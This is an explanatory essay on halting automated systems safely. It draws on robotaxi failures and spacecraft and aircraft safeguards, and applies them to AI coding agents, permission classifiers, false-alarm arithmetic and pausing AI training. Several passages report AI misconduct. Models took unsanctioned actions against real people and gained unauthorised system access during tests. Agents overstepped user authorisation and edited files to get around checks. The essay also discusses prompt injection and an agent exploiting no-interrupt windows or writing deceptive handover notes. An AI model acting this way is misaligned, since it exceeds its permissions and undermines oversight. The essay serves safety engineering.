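The engineers therefore disabled most of the automatic responses, so a fault would only put a message on an operator's console. They strengthened one response, because the burn could not succeed if the spacecraft lost track of its orientation. If the program that estimated the orientation stopped responding, the computer would now reboot and then turn the spacecraft back to the burn direction instead of entering safe mode. Operators could check five signals to see whether the engine was firing. They would intervene only if at least four indicated that it was not, since interrupting a good burn because of a bad sensor could have ruined the mission.

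The burn went smoothly, so it did not test these plans, but they are still a useful model for suspending an automatic halt. The team rehearsed before launch, suspended the halt for a single manoeuvre, added staff to watch for faults and restored normal protection afterwards. Operators who can exempt critical tasks from halting may call every task critical. LADEE's team could justify its exemption because it had worked out what the mission would lose with each five minutes of delay.

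A safe state can also become unsafe if the system stays in it too long. In July 2026, some of Waymo's driverless taxis ran out of charge while idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Standing still was reasonable while the cars had enough charge to drive away.

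### Can the system get there? The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next, and warns that the reports probably present the company as favorably as possible.

The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped only because its software detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

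Cruise had assumed that its software could tell which collisions made it safe to move. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the type of impact determined whether a car pulled over out of traffic or stayed put. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. A car parked at the roadside is normally safe, but this car could not get there without injuring someone, and it was already in a better state when it first stopped. Emergency crews later asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

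The industry calls the intended destination a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. It also leaves out the risk of getting there. Koopman suggests that the design, which contributed to a much worse injury, may have been a reaction to heavy criticism of earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic.

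California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise reported that the car would have stayed still with the updated software. Koopman proposes a broader rule. After a collision, a car does not move until its software has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, and it waits briefly for remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. This rule is better than a more accurate collision classifier alone, because it can still protect someone when the classifier is wrong. In this crash, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

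### Can it get there in time? The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for remote staff works only if they answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask remote staff to confirm that crossing is safe and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it began operating, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

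That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But at about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual and replies slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions, and Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops there of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it doesn't show how many cars blocked a junction. Waymo knew of two cases of emergency workers moving a car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow-truck operators spent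 hours removing Waymo's cars, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block the emergency services after an earthquake or fire.

Waymo's design depended on remote staff answering quickly, which is easy when cars get into difficulty separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute and a power cut causes 60 a minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. Each car behaves as it would on a normal day, when the wait is a few seconds.

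The cars had a safe state, which was to park out of the way, and most were able to drive there. But the order to park came almost an hour after the backlog began. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, which should bring the order sooner. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there need fewer confirmations. The protection lost depends on how often confirmations had prevented mistakes.

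One rule can cover both the Cruise and Waymo failures by basing how long a car waits on the harm that moving could do. Cruise's car moved after a collision, when it should have waited for as long as necessary because a car in that situation may be on top of someone. Waymo's cars kept waiting at dark traffic signals when they should have moved. A car there has a reasonably safe way to cross or pull over by itself, so the wait should have a time limit.

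### Does stopping depend on what has failed? The Wuhan outage

The closest case in 2026 is larger and less well explained. On the evening of 31 March, driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Firstpost reports that the failure affected at least 100 cars. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and later blamed a suspected system failure. They reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of other vehicles that had run into the back of stopped taxis.

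A Chinese technology column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the outage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. By this account, the loss triggered a response meant to minimise risk by stopping each car where it was. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and the car's emergency button and phone did not bring effective help. Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), pressed the button and reached an operator within seconds. FintecDaily also reports that Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fixes by September, though service had resumed in parts of the city in August. The lost connection is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

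If it is correct, the cars could brake without the connection but needed remote help to get out of the traffic lane, so part of the stopping procedure depended on the connection that had failed. The San Francisco power cut carried a similar risk, because it also disrupted the mobile networks that cars use to reach remote staff.

A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to use its own systems to handle lost communications or failed remote assistance. To comply, a car on an elevated road might have to keep driving to the next exit, staying fail-operational for a few minutes so that it can stop safely. It would also need a way to distinguish a lost connection from a collision, or it could repeat Cruise's mistake.

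### Three ways to stop a software agent

When a robotaxi stops in an awkward place, anyone on the street can see it, but a software agent can leave a system in an equally awkward state without anyone noticing, partly because "stopping the agent" can mean three different things.

| What the company does | What it prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops new actions | Anything the agent has not yet started | Actions already under way |
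| Stops the process | Any further activity by the agent's own program | Jobs the agent has handed to other systems |
| Undoes effects | Further harm from changes the company can reverse | Consequences outside the company's control |

Suppose the coding agent asks a cloud provider to delete a database, and the company shuts the agent down one second later. The provider still deletes the database. The agent may also have scheduled a job for midnight, which will run even after the agent is shut down. The company can prevent the job from running by revoking the agent's passwords and access keys before shutting it down, as long as the job uses them.

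Undoing what the suspect agent did is harder to combine with a halt, because repairs are also actions. Someone else needs to keep permission to make them.

### Halfway through moving a database

Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that the coding company asks its agent to move 400,000 customer records to a new database, and the agent copies each record and then deletes the original. The company halts the agent after 240,000 records. Neither database is now complete, and the company's application still reads the old one, so it can't find 60% of customers. The harm grows with every hour the company spends investigating, even though the agent has stopped.

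Halting fails here because the order of the work leaves no safe state to stop in. The agent should copy everything, check the copy, switch the application to the new database, and delete the old one only after a week without problems. It could then halt safely at almost every stage.

| Stage at which the halt comes | What it leaves | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or checking | A complete old database and an unused copy | Stop at once |
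| Switching the application | Orders going to both databases | Finish the switch or reverse it |
| Waiting for a week | A complete new database and an outdated old one | Stop at once |
| Deleting the old database | A complete new database | Stop at once, unless the new one is in doubt |

The exception is the switch to the new database, because halting partway splits the orders between two databases. Suppose the application runs on 12 servers that each take ten orders a minute, and the halt comes after five have switched. The new database then receives 50 orders a minute and the old one 70. After an hour, the new database has 3,000 orders and the old one has 4,200 more, and staff have to combine them by hand. If the whole switch takes two minutes, finishing it is much better than freezing it. If the company doubts the new database itself, it should switch the five servers back and transfer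 the few orders they have taken.

The switch is a critical event like LADEE's burn, so the company could suspend automatic halts while it happens. LADEE's engineers didn't have to worry that the spacecraft would exploit the suspension, but an agent that could declare or extend a "do not interrupt" period could use it to act without being automatically halted. The company should therefore have a short, tested program carry out the switch, limit the period to a few minutes and block the agent's access until the period ends.

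### Creating a safe state in advance

Planners of the early Apollo missions built a safe state into the route to the Moon by choosing a path that would bring the crew back to Earth if the engine failed to fire on arrival. Software engineers can build safe states into an agent's tasks in several ways.

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of progress from which work can restart. If the agent copies records in batches of 10,000 and saves a checkpoint after each batch, a halt leaves at most one batch in doubt. The restarted job may copy that batch again, so copying a record twice must have the same effect as copying it once. Overwriting customer 5,112's record twice is harmless, but adding a new record each time would create a duplicate.

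A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, so a halt partway through cancels the whole group. If the agent had been moving records between two tables of a single database, using a transaction for each batch would have kept every record in exactly one table at all times. An application that read only the old table would still have missed the customers in the new one, so the order of steps matters even with transactions.

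Transactions across two databases are riskier to interrupt. In the usual method, called two-phase commit, a coordinating program has each database prepare its change and, once both are ready, instructs them to complete it. If the coordinator stops between these two steps, neither database can safely complete or cancel the change alone, and both may keep the affected records locked until the coordinator is running again. The coordinator should be separate from the agent, because halting an agent in that role can lock customers out of their own records.

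Some steps, such as charging a card or sending an email, happen outside any transaction. For these the company needs a *compensating action*, which counteracts a step after it has taken effect. A refund almost completely compensates for a wrongful charge. A correction email is less satisfactory, since customers may already have acted on the first email.

Compensating actions usually have to run in reverse order. Suppose an agent has created a temporary database, opened network access to it and sent customers there. The company should send the customers back, close the access and then delete the database. Deleting it first would cut off everyone still using it. The company should decide on each compensating action before the agent takes the step it would undo. It should not rely on instructions written by an agent it now suspects, or let that agent carry out the compensating actions.

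In a *handover note*, the agent records for whoever takes over what it has finished, what is half-done, which other services rely on its work, and what will go wrong, and when, if nobody acts. The last item shows how soon someone must act after a halt. The agent has to keep the note up to date as it works, because it can't write one once halted. If the company stopped the agent because it suspected deception, the note could be misleading too, so the reader should check it against logs that the agent could not alter.

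Even with these methods, some tasks have no good place to stop. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the same problem in robotics, where a failed attempt can damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its plan. The robot then needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help. The coding company can at least identify such tasks and require a person's approval before the agent begins one.

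### Stopping many agents at once

A company that loses confidence in a model will probably want to stop every agent that uses it. Suppose it has 200 agents. If each handover takes ten minutes and four people share the work, they will need more than eight hours. A half-finished task that is safe to leave for an hour may not be safe to leave that long. As at Waymo, a plan that works for one stopped system can fail when many stop at once and need the same few people.

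Stopped systems can also obstruct each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent. Software agents can block one another in the same way if one stops while holding a lock on records that others need.

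The order of the steps in a halt therefore matters. Unless the agents are doing serious damage, the company can first prevent all of them from starting new tasks, then let short tasks finish, and only then stop the processes. It should deal first with the tasks that can be left unfinished for the least time. Waymo eventually did something similar when it told its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

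### Agents that other services depend on

Sometimes the agent's work is itself a safeguard. Suppose an agent renews the security certificates that let browsers trust a company's website. If the next certificate expires in 20 days, the company can safely halt the agent until then, provided somebody has noted the date. If the company halts an agent that moves traffic away from failing servers, customers may notice within minutes.

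A service like that needs a fail-operational design, with a standby ready to take over. The standby might be a fixed script, an older model or a person, but it must not share the fault that caused the halt. A second copy of the same model would not help if the company halted the first because it no longer trusted the model.

This problem could be most awkward at the coding company, if its monitor runs on the same model as the agent. An order to stop every copy of that model would then stop both. If the monitor stopped first, the agent would work unwatched until the order reached it, so the agent has to stop first.

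Companies often discover such dependencies only when something breaks. Koopman recommends practicing crisis responses regularly, and the coding company could include a real halt in its drills. It could stop one agent on a quiet morning, with engineers ready to restart it, and record which services failed and how long each took to fail.

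## The cost of false alarms and needless shutdowns

A badly timed halt can do harm by itself, as it did when robotaxis stopped in traffic. Needless halts and false alarms also do gradual harm, because people who keep losing time to a safeguard learn to ignore or bypass it.

### Why most alarms are false

The coding company's monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in 200, yet fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The reason is the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, which in this example is one in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

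share of alarms that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 100, that share would be only about 2%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 16%. A safer agent would make each alarm less informative. If the agent took ten harmful actions a month instead of 100, only one alarm in about 530 would be real, and staff would have almost as many alarms to read as before.

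The same arithmetic applies to shutdowns. Suppose the main monitor fails once in 20 months, and a daily check for such failures gives a false alarm on 1% of days. Over those roughly 600 days, the check raises about six false alarms for one real failure. If every alarm halted the agent, about six halts in seven would be needless, even though the check is right on 99% of the days when the monitor is working.

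### Filtering alarms in two stages

One remedy is to examine each alarm again before acting on it, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. Its first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again in a second stage and reasons before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates as of March 2026. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

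| | False alarms | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The final miss rate of 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

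At the running example's base rate, the first stage alone would raise 85,000 false alarms and 93 true ones a month. Adding the second stage would reduce these to 4,000 and 83, raising the share of alarms that are real from 0.1% to 2%. If the coding company added an equally selective second stage to its own monitor, its false alarms would fall from 5,000 to about 235 and its true alarms from 95 to 84. More than a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real, and staff would read about 11 a day instead of 170. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company's monitor already clears most of the easy cases.

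The shorter queue comes with about 11 more misses a month. The company still catches more real problems with it if staff would have overlooked more than 11 of the 95 true alarms in the longer queue, and if they act on every true alarm in the shorter one.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The classifier never reads the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to talk it into a bad decision. For the same reason, the classifier would not be directly affected if the assumption about visible reasoning failed.

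### Why an independent test found more misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine software operations, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but deliberately left it ambiguous which items the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, whereas Anthropic's figure was 17%.

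Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check, because version control usually makes them easy to inspect. When the agents in the test could not find the command they expected, they often edited the underlying files to get the same result. Such edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that did not.

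Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Because someone had noticed each one, these actions may be easier to detect than average.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a further cause by running the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two rival agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 actions that went too far (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference that could be chance.

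In 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions across the three products, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects. The test's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include this limit. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and replayed the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from the original run because the checker's answers can vary between runs.) Better instructions reduced both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold cannot do.

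Stating the rules also reduced the need for the checker. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none attempted an out-of-bounds action. But Yang and colleagues had taken the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. A company would have to write its own and would probably leave some out.

The independent results are therefore a poor estimate of how auto mode performs on ordinary work, and Ji and colleagues say the results do not contradict Anthropic's figure. The results are a better guide for a company whose staff give vague instructions on shared systems. They also show how much the base rate affects the chance that an alarm is correct. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the first test, reports that 142 of the 253 actions went too far. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and 22 others, so 55% of its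 blocks were correct, compared with the 2% calculated above, even though the classifier was much less accurate on these cases.

A low miss rate can also be misleading when false alarms are ignored. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with a stronger one, and misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model refused to answer every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

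### From a false alarm to a needless stop

In auto mode, a single false alarm doesn't stop the agent. The agent stops only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, Claude Code then ends the process.

This rule causes needless stops more often on ambiguous tasks than on routine work. If false alarms are independent and occur on 0.4% of harmless actions, it takes about 5,000 such actions to reach 20 blocks, and three blocks in a row almost never happen. At the 31.9% rate from the ambiguous tasks, three blocks in a row come after an average of 44 harmless actions. A company that tested the rule only on routine work would not expect its unattended agents to keep stopping on ambiguous tasks.

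### Continuing, falling back or halting

Suppose the coding company suspects that its agent's reasoning no longer reflects what drives its actions. Let *p* be the probability that this assumption has failed, and let *H* be the cost of a month's halt, measured in missed harmful actions. The expected monthly costs are:

- **Continuing with the main monitor:** 5 + 55p
- **Falling back to the action-only detector:** 30
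- **Halting the agent:** H

The company can estimate *H* from its earlier figures. If blocking a harmless action costs $1, a month's halt costs about $1 million. The average harmful action costs about $51,000, so the halt costs as much as about 20 misses, and *H* is about 20. If the halt also drove customers away, *H* might be 40.

As calculated earlier, falling back beats continuing when *p* is above about 45%. Halting beats continuing when *p* is above (H − 5) / 55. With H = 20, that threshold is 27%. With H = 40, it is 64%, but falling back is already better at that point, so halting is never the best choice.

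| Cost of a month's halt | p below 27% | p from 27% to 45% | p above 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 misses | Continue | Halt | Halt |
| 40 misses | Continue | Continue | Fall back |

Halting is better than falling back when *H* is below 30, whatever the value of *p*. A better fallback therefore makes halting worthwhile less often. If the company runs both detectors together, and staff can keep up with nearly twice as many false alarms, it misses at most 5 + 25*p* harmful actions. With *H* = 20, halting is then sure to be the best choice only if *p* is above 60%.

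How much an alarm about the assumption raises *p* depends on the base rate. Suppose a test detects 80% of such failures and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the assumption holds. If the company had put the chance of failure at 10% before the test, an alarm raises it to 64%. If it had put the chance at 1%, an alarm raises it only to 14%. With H = 20 and only the three options above, the company should halt in the first case and continue in the second, so a rule of always halting on an alarm, or of never doing so, would be wrong in one of them.

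### When one miss could be catastrophic

These thresholds are based on the assumption that every miss is equally bad. Suppose instead that one miss in 1,000 causes a catastrophe as bad as 3,000 ordinary misses. The average miss is then four times as bad as before, while halting is no worse.

With H = 40, halting now beats continuing when 4 × (5 + 55*p*) is more than 40, which means when *p* is above about 9%. It also beats falling back, which now costs 120. Halting was never the best option before, but now it is best even at a fairly low level of doubt. If the average miss were more than eight times as costly as it was originally, halting would be best even when *p* was zero. In that case the company should not have been running the agent under this monitor at all, whatever it believed about the reasoning.

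Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. If each miss has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, five misses a month give about a 6% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, and sixty give about a 51% chance. A company that could not survive a catastrophe would have no later years over which to average its losses, so it may reasonably limit the yearly chance of one and halt the agent before average costs alone would justify it. Halting also keeps more options open, because the company can usually restart the agent but cannot reverse a catastrophe.

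This supports stopping the dangerous activity, but not necessarily everything else. If only deletions can cause a catastrophe, the company can block just deletions, as it would during a monitor outage.

### Do needless shutdowns cost only money?

The direct cost of false alarms is an incomplete guide to how many a company should accept, because it leaves out any effect on safety. If staff spend five minutes on each of 5,000 false alarms a month, they spend about 417 hours. At $60 an hour, this costs $25,000, or about half as much as one average harmful action. On direct cost alone, the company should accept far more false alarms to catch one more harmful action.

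But this calculation holds only if people respond to the 5,000th alarm as they did to the first. When only one alarm in 54 is real, an employee who dismisses every alarm unread is right more than 98% of the time. If this habit, called *alarm fatigue*, made staff miss five of the 95 true alarms, the harm would cost about ten times as much as the hours spent on false alarms.

Small aircraft can carry systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, yet such crashes continue. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, write that systems prone to false alarms are "often ignored or disabled by operators". They judge the systems ineffective from accident rates, which don't show how many of the pilots who crashed had dismissed a warning. Experimental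 evidence comes from the 1,053-person trial of Claude Code, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

Users also switch safeguards off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as the Python interpreter, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

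Users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.99% of actions if one in 10,000 were harmful. Users' bypassing of checks is stronger evidence, because those users have given up the chance to refuse anything.

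A safeguard that people avoid can protect less than a weaker one they leave on. Suppose the coding company's employees are so tired of interruptions that they move a quarter of the agent's work outside the main monitor. The monitor then catches about 71 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 95. With the second stage described earlier, it would catch 84 if everyone left it on. Anthropic made a similar trade with auto mode, which replaces frequent prompts with a classifier that interrupts less. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest permission rules while it is running, which closes one of the gaps they had made.

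### Attackers and the pressure to relax

If false alarms can stop an agent, an attacker may try to cause them. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page persuade an unattended coding agent to send a password to an outside address. Auto mode correctly blocks the attempt, but if the agent tries three times in a row, Claude Code ends the process. The attacker doesn't get the password but still stops the work. If the agent was installing a security update, the company's systems remain vulnerable.

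A company-wide halt would be a more attractive target for attackers. The company can reduce this risk by stopping only the affected session unless several unrelated sessions show the same problem. A more patient attacker could trigger false alarms for weeks, wait for staff to raise the alarm threshold, and then attempt something harmful.

Staff may raise the threshold even when no attacker is involved. The daily check described above causes about six needless halts for each real failure. Every needless halt delays work and prompts complaints, but the benefit of a halt that prevents harm may not be visible. A manager who judges the check by its visible results will usually conclude that it is too sensitive. Koopman suggested that similar pressure may have shaped the Cruise car's instruction to pull over after a collision.

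Raising a threshold is sometimes right, as the calculations for the second stage show. The company should require anyone who proposes a higher threshold to state how many more harmful actions would get through, as measured with planted cases. Otherwise they will report only the reduction in false alarms.

So needless shutdowns can reduce safety even when the halt goes smoothly. They come closest to costing only money when they are rare, when the people they annoy cannot switch the safeguard off, and when outsiders cannot trigger them. Those conditions are easiest to meet for a narrow class of actions whose harm is large and irreversible. Of the coding agent's 1,000 monthly deletions, 995 are harmless. If the company made its monitor so sensitive to deletions that it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones instead of 0.5%, staff would receive about 45 more false alarms a month, an increase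 of less than 1%. Preventing even one more wrongful deletion a year would save $1 million.

Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user with a legitimate reason to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

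### A safety system that puts avoiding crashes last

The US Air Force did more than most to address the problem of false alarms. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they become disoriented or lose consciousness during a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up sharply and returns control to the pilot.

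*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles in order of priority. The system must first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot, and last prevent collisions, which is its purpose.

The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a system that switches itself off if it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if it cannot determine whether a crash is imminent, so in the terms used earlier, it fails open. This is reasonable for a backup to a pilot who is nearly always in control, but an AI agent working unattended has no such pilot.

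The designers gave priority to not interfering because pilots can turn the system off. They therefore measured how late it had to act. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. This showed the latest point at which a pilot would still consider an automatic recovery too early. The system has to act between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground, an interval called the *nuisance budget*.

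Earlier warning systems measured height above the ground instead of time. They also depended on the pilot to respond, which an unconscious pilot cannot do. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the new system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted it. These pilots knew the system well, so their views may differ from those of pilots in ordinary squadrons.

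Air Combat Command reports that testing of the automatic ground collision avoidance system covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but according to Lyons and colleagues, that figure was the designers' goal, based on past accidents. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system.

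The VAIL project goes further and credits the system with reducing deaths from such crashes in F-16s to zero, which can be true only of aircraft that have it. On 8 December 2020, an F-16 without the system crashed at night in Michigan, killing its pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation. At one point the aircraft was diving at 45 degrees through 7,500 feet, and an immediate hard pull-up would have recovered it within about 2,000 feet. The aircraft's ground-warning system would have given the pilot no warning, because it relied on a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft that could not measure height at such steep angles.

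An automatic system might have saved the pilot, but the pilot had been trying to realign the navigation equipment in flight, and its orientation data may have been unreliable. A system designed to put doing no harm first might have switched itself off just when the pilot needed it.

The Air Force's decision to rank avoiding interruptions above preventing crashes can itself save lives, because a system that pilots leave on can save more of them than a more sensitive one that they disable. The ranking also depends on designers being able to calculate the last moment at which an aircraft can recover. Nobody can do that for a coding agent about to delete a customer's records. For such actions, the coding company should put preventing harm first and make sure that the employees interrupted by the safeguard cannot turn it off. The Air Force's ranking makes more sense for ordinary edits that the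 company can reverse.

Fewer false alarms can also encourage people to rely too much on a safeguard. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively. If the coding company's staff rarely see an alarm, they might start giving the agent riskier work, so the company should keep testing the monitor with planted cases even when nobody complains about it.

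## Pausing AI training or testing, and deciding when to resume

When a company doubts something that many agents share, such as the way it contains them during tests, it may have to pause a whole programme of training or testing, not just halt one agent. Training is easier to stop safely than a taxi in traffic, because developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so a safe state already exists. It is harder to decide who can call a pause, how much it covers and what evidence would justify resuming.

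### Authority, scope and the way back

An engineer on call can halt a coding agent with little disruption. Stopping a training run leaves expensive computers idle and delays the work of people who may outrank that engineer, and if those people have to agree first, the run continues while they talk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI deals with this by setting a time limit. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The coding company's agent would take about 700 actions in that time, but the rule at least prevents the activity from continuing all week while the teams are still unsure.

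A pause that is too narrow leaves the same kind of fault in place elsewhere. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which its models train, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, such as tasks that rewarded cheating, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). But this work missed tests, especially those run by outside firms. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident also dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

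A pause that is too broad has a different problem, because it also stops the safety research and repairs that might end it.

Before a pause begins, or as soon afterwards as possible, the developer should write down what evidence would justify resuming. Pressure to restart grows every day, and people who set the conditions late can fit them to the evidence they already have. Anthropic did set conditions for another project that spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work.

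### The AI Security Institute's test runs

In late July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models on simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the Institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and had seen no clear need to tell models with alignment training to leave real people alone.

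In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8% of all runs, but in about one in five Mythos 5 runs. OpenAI explains that AISI called GPT-5.6 Sol's actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network and were not needed for the task. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

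The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection took much longer than the response because AISI had no monitor watching these tests as they ran. AISI also admits that it did not revisit its old judgement about internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. If that judgement had expired with each new generation of models, AISI would have had to review it.

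AISI stopped more tests than the alert required. Staff first found the problem in one run, but they stopped all related tests and then reviewed every run, and found the same problem in nine others.

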